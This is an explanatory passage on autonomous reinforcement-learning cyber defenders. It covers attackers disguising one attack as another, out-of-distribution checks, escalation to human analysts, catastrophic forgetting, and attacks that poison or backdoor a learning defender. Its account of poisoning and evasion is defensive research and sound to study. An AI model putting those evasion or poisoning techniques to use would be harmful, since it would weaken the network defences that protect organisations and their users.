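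The rule that identified the attacker perfectly in CAGE Challenge 2 could misidentify a disguised one. A Meander attacker that waited until the fifth step to scan a second machine would pass for B-line, and the defender would then use the B-line specialist for the rest of the episode. When Foley, Wang and colleagues tested two versions of that specialist against Meander, they scored −145 and −270, compared with −18 for the Meander specialist. A B-line attacker would gain much less by imitating Meander, because the Meander specialist scored −25 against B-line. Nobody seems to have tested these imitations, and waiting would slow the attacker down somewhat. But the scores are a reason for designers to check how each specialist performs when the controller chooses it by mistake.

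CardiffUni may have chosen the wrong specialist when it failed against the attackers that Potteiger and colleagues trained in 2026, but they didn't test this.

Imitating another attack has two drawbacks. A thief posing as a flooding attacker has to produce something like a flood, which reveals that an attack is under way. The thief also has to know how the defender will respond. This form of disguise therefore makes most sense if the imitated attack draws a response that does not interfere with the real one.

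### Hedging between responses

One reply to this objection is that a defender doesn't have to commit itself to the most likely explanation. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) gives the usual rule. For each possible defence x, the defender calculates

U(x) = Σ_θ P(θ | E) R(x, θ)

where θ is the attacker's type, E is the evidence so far and R is the defender's reward. It then chooses a defence with a high average, taking into account how the attackers might respond. Suppose a defender has three responses, with the following probabilities of stopping each attack:

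| Response | Theft | Flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised for theft | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Specialised for flooding | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| General | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Ignoring other costs, the general response is best when the probability of theft is between about 38% and 57%. Outside that range, the defender does better on average with a specialised response.

This protects the defender while it is uncertain, but a good imitation makes it confident. If a thief's disguise raises the defender's estimated probability of flooding to 90%, the flooding response has the highest average, at 0.82, but it stops the theft with a probability of only 0.1. The general response would have stopped it with a probability of 0.6.

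The defender can guard against this by including "theft that looks like flooding" in its list of tasks. If the imitation is perfect, further evidence won't change the relative odds of real flooding and imitation, which depend on how often thieves imitate flooding. If thieves account for more than about 38% of apparent floods, the defender should use the general response. Otherwise, it should keep using the flooding response and accept that some thieves will succeed. But thieves can respond to the defender's choice, so it can't safely assume their share will stay the same.

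A more cautious defender could always use the general response, which guarantees 0.6 against both attacks but gives up 0.3 against every attacker that isn't imitating anything. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) considers a related uncertainty, in which the defender doesn't know how much the attacker has learned about the network, and argues that a defence should work well against a range of possibilities. It also suggests that the defender can leak misleading information about its defences. In principle, this could make imitation harder, because the attacker might be wrong about which response a disguise would draw.

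### Taking actions that reveal more

The defender can also choose actions partly for the evidence they produce. Suppose it places a decoy database in the network, which a thief would contact with probability 0.3 per step and a flooding attacker with probability 0.02. If the defender initially puts the probability of theft at 10%, contact on the first step raises it to about 63%, enough to make the theft response the best choice. The thief can keep up the imitation by avoiding the decoy, but unless it can tell the decoy from the real database, it must avoid both.

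More detailed monitoring can speed up recognition in the same way. In the worked example, suppose additional logs reveal the warning event in 40% of the disguised attack's steps instead of 25%, while the ordinary rate stays at 10%. The average evidence rises from 0.09 to 0.31 nats per step, and the defender reaches even odds in about 15 steps instead of 50. The defender would therefore save time even if it spent a few steps turning on those logs.

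Du and Kiekintveld's defender can make a machine's logs more detailed without disturbing users, and it can also place decoys. When it meets a decoy, an Enticed attacker may carry on and reveal itself, while an Avoidant attacker withdraws. The withdrawal protects that machine but may leave the defender with less evidence about where the attacker will go next.

In their trials, the defender sometimes used both of its decoys against the Enticed attacker within the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. Against the Avoidant attacker, it sometimes isolated and rebooted machines repeatedly while still unsure which type it faced, interrupting users unnecessarily. A defender therefore has to weigh better evidence against the disruption and resources needed to get it, and it may need to save some of its investigative tools for later in the attack.

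## What a defender should do when no known attack fits

Task inference can settle on a known task even when none fits. Suppose a defender knows only about theft and flooding and considers them equally likely. It then observes something with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring during theft and a one-in-a-billion chance during flooding. Bayes' rule gives theft a probability of 99.9%, so the defender responds confidently to a theft, although thefts almost never look like this.

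To avoid this mistake, the defender has to check whether even the best-matching known task explains the observations well enough. This is a form of *out-of-distribution detection*, which means checking whether a situation lies outside what a system was trained on. A defender that finds no good match can refer the case to a person, take a cautious action, or try to learn from it.

### Checking for unfamiliar changes

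Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, added such a check to a defender in CAGE Challenge 2. The defender is *neurosymbolic*, which means that it combines learned components with explicit rules, here arranged in a behaviour tree. The check works on *transitions*, each consisting of an observation, the defender's action and the next observation:

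1. Before deployment, run the trained defender against one attacker for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps and record every transition.
2. During an attack, look up the last observation and action in the record to find what has followed them before.
3. If the new observation has never followed them, or the transition's probability in the record is no higher than a threshold ρ, treat the situation as unfamiliar.

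A small neural network does the lookup, but it behaves much like a table of counts. Samaddar and colleagues made separate records for B-line and Meander, each taking about 27 hours to generate. They then ran the defender against the same two attackers again. Since the records covered both attackers, every alarm was false. The table shows how many of 1,000 episodes contained at least one false alarm.

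| Threshold ρ | Meander | B-line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ρ at zero, the check flags only transitions that are missing from the record. If the probability is a transition's share of the million recorded, raising ρ to 0.00001 also flags any transition that occurred ten times or fewer. Each of those is rare, but there are so many of them that almost every episode includes one. Samaddar and colleagues therefore kept ρ at zero, so the check treats a transition as familiar if it occurred even once before.

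They next tested RedSwitch, the attacker that starts as Meander and changes to B-line partway through. They report that the check detected the change at the next step. The defender then restored the affected machine and switched to its policy for B-line. This made the situation familiar again, with no more than two flagged transitions per episode. Without the restoration, the defender still switched policies but the network kept entering unfamiliar states, probably because Meander had left it in a condition that never arises against B-line alone.

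To imitate an unknown attacker, the researchers deleted the defender's policy and record for B-line and repeated the test. The check again detected the change promptly, and flagged far more transitions per episode than before. This is good evidence that the method can detect a change of strategy. But the defender can see in the simulator how far each machine has been compromised, and B-line does not disguise its actions as ordinary activity.

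### Why a disguised attack may look familiar

An attack made up entirely of familiar steps will pass a check for unfamiliar ones. Wagner and Soto designed their disguised attack on pH to do this.

In the earlier example, a warning event occurs in 10% of steps during ordinary use, 50% during the known attack and 25% during the disguised version. Steps with and without the event are both familiar, so a check on single steps would never raise an alarm. Over 100 steps, ordinary use averages 10 events with a standard deviation of 3, and the known attack averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The disguised attack averages 25, which is five standard deviations from each of those averages. A check on the total would therefore flag an attack that Bayesian matching had classified as ordinary use.

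The attacker can respond by reducing the rate further. At 12%, the attack produces about 12 events in 100 steps, which is well within the usual variation, so the check is unlikely to detect it. Checking for unfamiliar situations is therefore most useful against disguises that resemble neither ordinary use nor a known attack.

The check can also raise false alarms, because ordinary use changes too. Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021), in *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, trained classifiers on traffic from Locked Shields, a large annual cyber-defence exercise. A classifier trained on the 2017 exercise wrongly flagged 3% of harmless traffic from that year and 6% from 2018. One trained on the 2018 exercise wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless traffic from that year and 5% from 2017. These were ordinary attack classifiers, but a check for unfamiliar situations would have the same problem,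 perhaps more severely, because a harmless change such as a new backup system is itself unfamiliar.

### Handing over to a person

Samaddar and colleagues argue that a trustworthy defender should pass situations it can't handle to human experts, although their experiment used an automatic response. People did better in Nyberg and colleagues' trial, which gives some reason to expect that they would here too.

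A false alarm takes up an analyst's time. If a step lasts five seconds, as in Du and Kiekintveld's test network, a day contains about 173 episodes of 100 steps. The 1.5% rate for Meander with ρ at zero would then mean two or three false alarms a day, and the next threshold would mean at least 173. Palmer and colleagues point out that analysts already face so much data that they are less likely to make decisions in time. They describe a design in which the learned system offers a short list of actions, and a person chooses one or does something else. This could shorten the delay, but the list may be poor in the situations that the defender doesn't understand.

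The delay matters most against fast attackers. The criminal intruders in CrowdStrike's data took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so an analyst who takes half an hour to respond will often be too late. The same delay makes little difference against a spy who stays for months.

### Acting cautiously in the meantime

A defender can limit the damage while it waits. It might turn on more detailed logs, temporarily disconnect a machine, or restore one to a clean state as in Samaddar and colleagues' experiment. Restoring a machine returns the network to a condition the defender knows. But it interrupts users and may destroy evidence an analyst would need, so it is harder to undo than disconnecting the machine.

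These actions take effect almost immediately, and a false alarm burdens users instead of analysts. Suppose disconnecting a machine for half an hour does 1 unit of harm, and leaving an intruder on it for that time does an average of 20. Disconnecting it is worthwhile if more than 5% of the situations the check flags are real attacks. A defender with many false alarms could easily fall below 5% and do more harm than good, as some of Nyberg and colleagues' defenders did.

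An intruder could also exploit a predictable response to unfamiliar activity by doing something strange on a healthy machine so that the defender disconnects it. Limiting how many machines the defender can disconnect without approval would reduce the harm.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues consider an extreme form of caution they call "Whitelisting Hell", in which the defender blocks all traffic outside narrow approved ranges that change over time. An attacker would have to predict the ranges and produce traffic that fits them, but legitimate users would also find it hard to do anything new. The researchers present this as a possible outcome of automated attack and defence, and haven't tested it.

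### Learning from the new attack

The defender has to learn if it is to be prepared for the same attack next time, because neither a person's decision nor a cautious action prepares it. In Samaddar and colleagues' 2026 work on predicting an attacker's actions, a defender with no learned model of the attacker it faces takes a simple first step by logging what happens for later analysis.

Learning is the slowest response. The experiment described below took 400,000 steps to teach a defender to handle a second attacker, which would be about 23 days at five seconds a step. In practice, researchers would have to reproduce the attack in a simulator, and the defender would remain vulnerable until they had. Whether a defender can be retrained also depends on its design. Potteiger and colleagues could retrain KEEP against their new attackers but left out CardiffUni, because its hand-written rule for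 choosing a specialist didn't fit their training method.

A false alarm can do more lasting harm here than with the other responses. If the defender learns from a backup that someone mislabelled as a theft, it may interfere with every later backup.

Learning a new task can make a defender worse at earlier ones, even when what it learns is correct. *Continual learning* means learning a series of tasks while keeping the ability to do the earlier ones. Neural networks are bad at this by default, because training on a new task changes the parameters that store the old ones. The resulting loss of earlier skill is called *catastrophic forgetting*.

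Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, divide remedies for forgetting into three families. Regularisation penalises changes that would disturb earlier learning. Replay stores some old examples and mixes them into later training. Architectural methods give each new task its own parameters. They trained an attack detector on four successive sets of traffic. Its final accuracy was 0.5% with no remedy, 3% and 7% with two regularisation methods, and 99.9% with replay that always included ordinary traffic.

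The detector only had to label traffic, so a defence policy might behave differently. Still, Potteiger and colleagues also succeeded with a kind of replay, mixing the old attackers into KEEP's retraining. Replay requires the defender's owners to keep old examples, or working simulations of old attackers, as long as those attacks remain a threat.

### The Kent method

At the University of Kent, Sylvester and de Lemos (2025), in *Knowledge Retention for Generic Reinforcement Learning Policies in Autonomous Cyber Defence*, tried to avoid that requirement. They keep a frozen copy of the earlier policy and penalise the new one for departing from it. For an action a that the defender takes after observing o, let

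r = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

The training loss, which the algorithm tries to make small, then includes an extra term

c [(r − 1) − ln r]

The term is zero if both policies give the action the same probability. If the earlier policy gave it a probability of 0.8, the bracket is about 0.19 when the new policy gives it 0.4, and about 1.40 when the new policy gives it 0.08. The coefficient c sets how strongly the earlier policy constrains the new one. If c is too high, the defender can't learn the new attack, and if it is too low, the defender forgets the old one. Sylvester and de Lemos used 0.002 for their main results.

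They trained defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 for 600,000 steps against either Meander or B-line, then for 400,000 steps against the other. They repeated every arrangement from ten random starting points. The table shows the sum of each defender's final average scores against the two attackers.

| Simulated users | Order of training | Standard method | Kent method | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
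| No | Meander, then B-line | −64.4 | −44.8 | 30.5% |
| No | B-line, then Meander | −58.0 | −48.8 | 15.8% |
| Yes | Meander, then B-line | −50.2 | −49.5 | 1.5% |
| Yes | B-line, then Meander | −100.0 | −59.4 | 40.6% |

The paper's headline 22.11% improvement over standard training is the average of the last column, but the improvement depended heavily on the order of training. With users active, standard training on B-line and then Meander lowered the defender's score against B-line from −24.9 to −70.0, and the Kent method prevented most of that loss. In the opposite order, standard training caused little forgetting, so there was little to prevent. The two methods also started from separately trained specialists, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In the case with the largest gain, the Kent specialist was already about ten points better in total before training against the second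 attacker.

In three of the four cases, remembering the old attacker made the Kent defender slightly worse than the standard one against the attacker it had faced most recently.

Two attackers are too few to show that a defender can keep learning for years. Sylvester and de Lemos added a third, but it was a hybrid that begins like Meander and ends like B-line. A defender that had trained on Meander and B-line scored −19.1 against the hybrid before practising on it and −19.6 afterwards, so there was nothing new to learn. Order mattered here too, as defenders that began with the hybrid finished with a total of −68.8 if they met Meander next and −88.7 if they met B-line next. A higher c improved the worse total.

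The method's main advantage is that training doesn't require the old attacker. This advantage is weakened because c must be chosen for each combination, and checking whether c is high enough to prevent forgetting requires the old attacker. The penalty also applies only to situations that arise while the defender practises against the new attacker. Meander and B-line attack the same machines with the same actions, so practice against one presumably covers many of the situations that matter against the other. If a new attack produces very different observations, the penalty might not protect the defender's old responses.

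### Returning to a forgotten disguise

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues hypothesise that an attacker could exploit a defender's forgetting by keeping to one kind of disguise for a long time, while the defender adapts, and then suddenly switching to another that the defender hasn't practised against recently. They illustrate this with a small generative model that becomes unstable when part of its training data disappears and later returns. The illustration involves no attacker or computer network.

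The Kent results show how much an attacker could gain from such a switch. After standard training on B-line and then Meander with users active, the defender would lose 70 points an episode instead of 25 if the attacker returned to B-line. Nobody seems to have tested an attacker that causes this deliberately. It would have to know roughly when the defender learns and from what, and keep using a disguise for a long time as it became less effective.

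As a safeguard, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose keeping a small memory of representative past examples for retraining. The double-oracle algorithm keeps a population of past opponents for a similar purpose. Ariffin and colleagues' results suggest that a memory can work well for detectors, provided that old disguises stay in it after attackers have stopped using them.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which an attacker and a traffic classifier learned continuously from each other. The attacker soon fooled the classifier reliably, then abruptly lost the ability. The classifier's accuracy recovered briefly, then settled at about 40%. The researchers couldn't explain that figure, but 40% of the classifier's samples were harmless, so a classifier that labelled everything harmless would score 40%. This was a single run, and the starting network may have been unstable,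 but it shows that continuous learning can make a defender worse even when nobody has corrupted its data.

### Feeding the defender false experience

An attacker could poison a defender that learns from live attacks, making it worse in general or teaching it to ignore a particular attack.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence* (Han, Hubczenko and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates poisoning on an emulated network of 100 machines. The defender learned to keep an intruder from reaching a critical server by isolating machines or moving the server. During training, the attacker could make a few compromised machines appear clean and a few clean ones appear compromised. It chose the false readings that would make the defender's best action look worst. It couldn't inspect the defender's policy, so it trained a substitute on the part of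 the network it could see.

In the strongest version, the attacker changed up to four readings per step from a fixed set of ten, and the intruder then took the critical server in almost all the experiments. The attack worked against two learning algorithms, although the attacker's substitute used only one of them. Keeping the algorithm secret would therefore not have protected the defender.

The attacker in Han and colleagues' experiment altered the readings directly, which requires control over some of the sensors or their reports. An intruder who can only disguise their activity could achieve something similar, though much less precisely, by hiding on one machine and causing suspicious activity on another. The attacker in the experiment also poisoned the defender's original training, but the danger would be similar if the defender kept training after deployment.

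*Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) found in experiments on image classifiers that poisoned data can also stop a continual learner from acquiring a future task, even if the data for that task are clean. This damage is hard to notice at the time because the defender's owners can't test the defender on a task that hasn't arrived.

### Safeguards for a defender that keeps learning

Han and colleagues' own countermeasure tries to undo the attack. For each training example, the defender assumes that an attacker has changed the readings to make its best action look worse, and searches for changes that would make that action look better. With this countermeasure, the intruder took the server in less than 30% of experiments on average, down from almost 100%. It helped even when the defender misjudged the number of false readings, and in most cases it did little harm when there was no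 attack. However, searching through every machine slowed training considerably, and an attacker that knew about the countermeasure might choose its false readings differently.

A defender can also make learning reversible. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) proposes saving the model before each new task, testing the updated model for signs of poisoning, and restoring the saved version if there are any. The test measures how much the update changed the model and compares the result with a threshold set from one task known to be clean. A system that learns continuously from live data may have no natural point at which to save and test the model. *Online AutoML* (2026) cites a survey that describes such systems as particularly vulnerable because they lack offline checks.

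Inspecting model updates may also miss poisoned training data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) studied water plants that train a shared detector by sending model updates to a central server. It found that most rules for rejecting suspicious updates failed when a plant followed the training procedure but used corrupted data, because the resulting update looked normal. It recommends checking the data before training as well as the update afterwards.

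Such checks have limits. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) proved that no method that penalises changes to a model's parameters can guarantee that the model converges on good performance if an attacker can poison a fixed share of all tasks with data that shift in a consistent direction. The learner can't tell this kind of poison from a genuine change in the world. The theorem doesn't directly cover the Kent method, which penalises changes in behaviour, but a network defender seems to face the same difficulty. A gradual change in traffic might come from new software or from an intruder preparing a disguise.

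The prospects are better if the attacker can poison only a limited number of tasks, however many tasks follow. Hu and Duan's defence compares the two latest updates to remove the influence of earlier ones, and discards tasks that appear poisoned. They prove that learning then converges. A network's owners could try to limit the number of poisoned tasks by letting the defender learn only from incidents that an analyst has confirmed, though this would slow learning.

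The stored examples that keep a detector from forgetting old attacks also need protection. When Ariffin and colleagues changed the labels on these examples, using a poisoning budget of 1%, their detector's accuracy fell to 0.5%, about the same as with no remedy for forgetting. An operator would notice that immediately. They also planted examples that taught the detector to accept any attack with a particular pattern of timing between packets. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but 95–100% of the attacks with that pattern got through. Rerunning a standard set of old attacks after each update would reveal ordinary forgetting, but would miss this backdoor unless one of the tests happened to use the attacker's timing.
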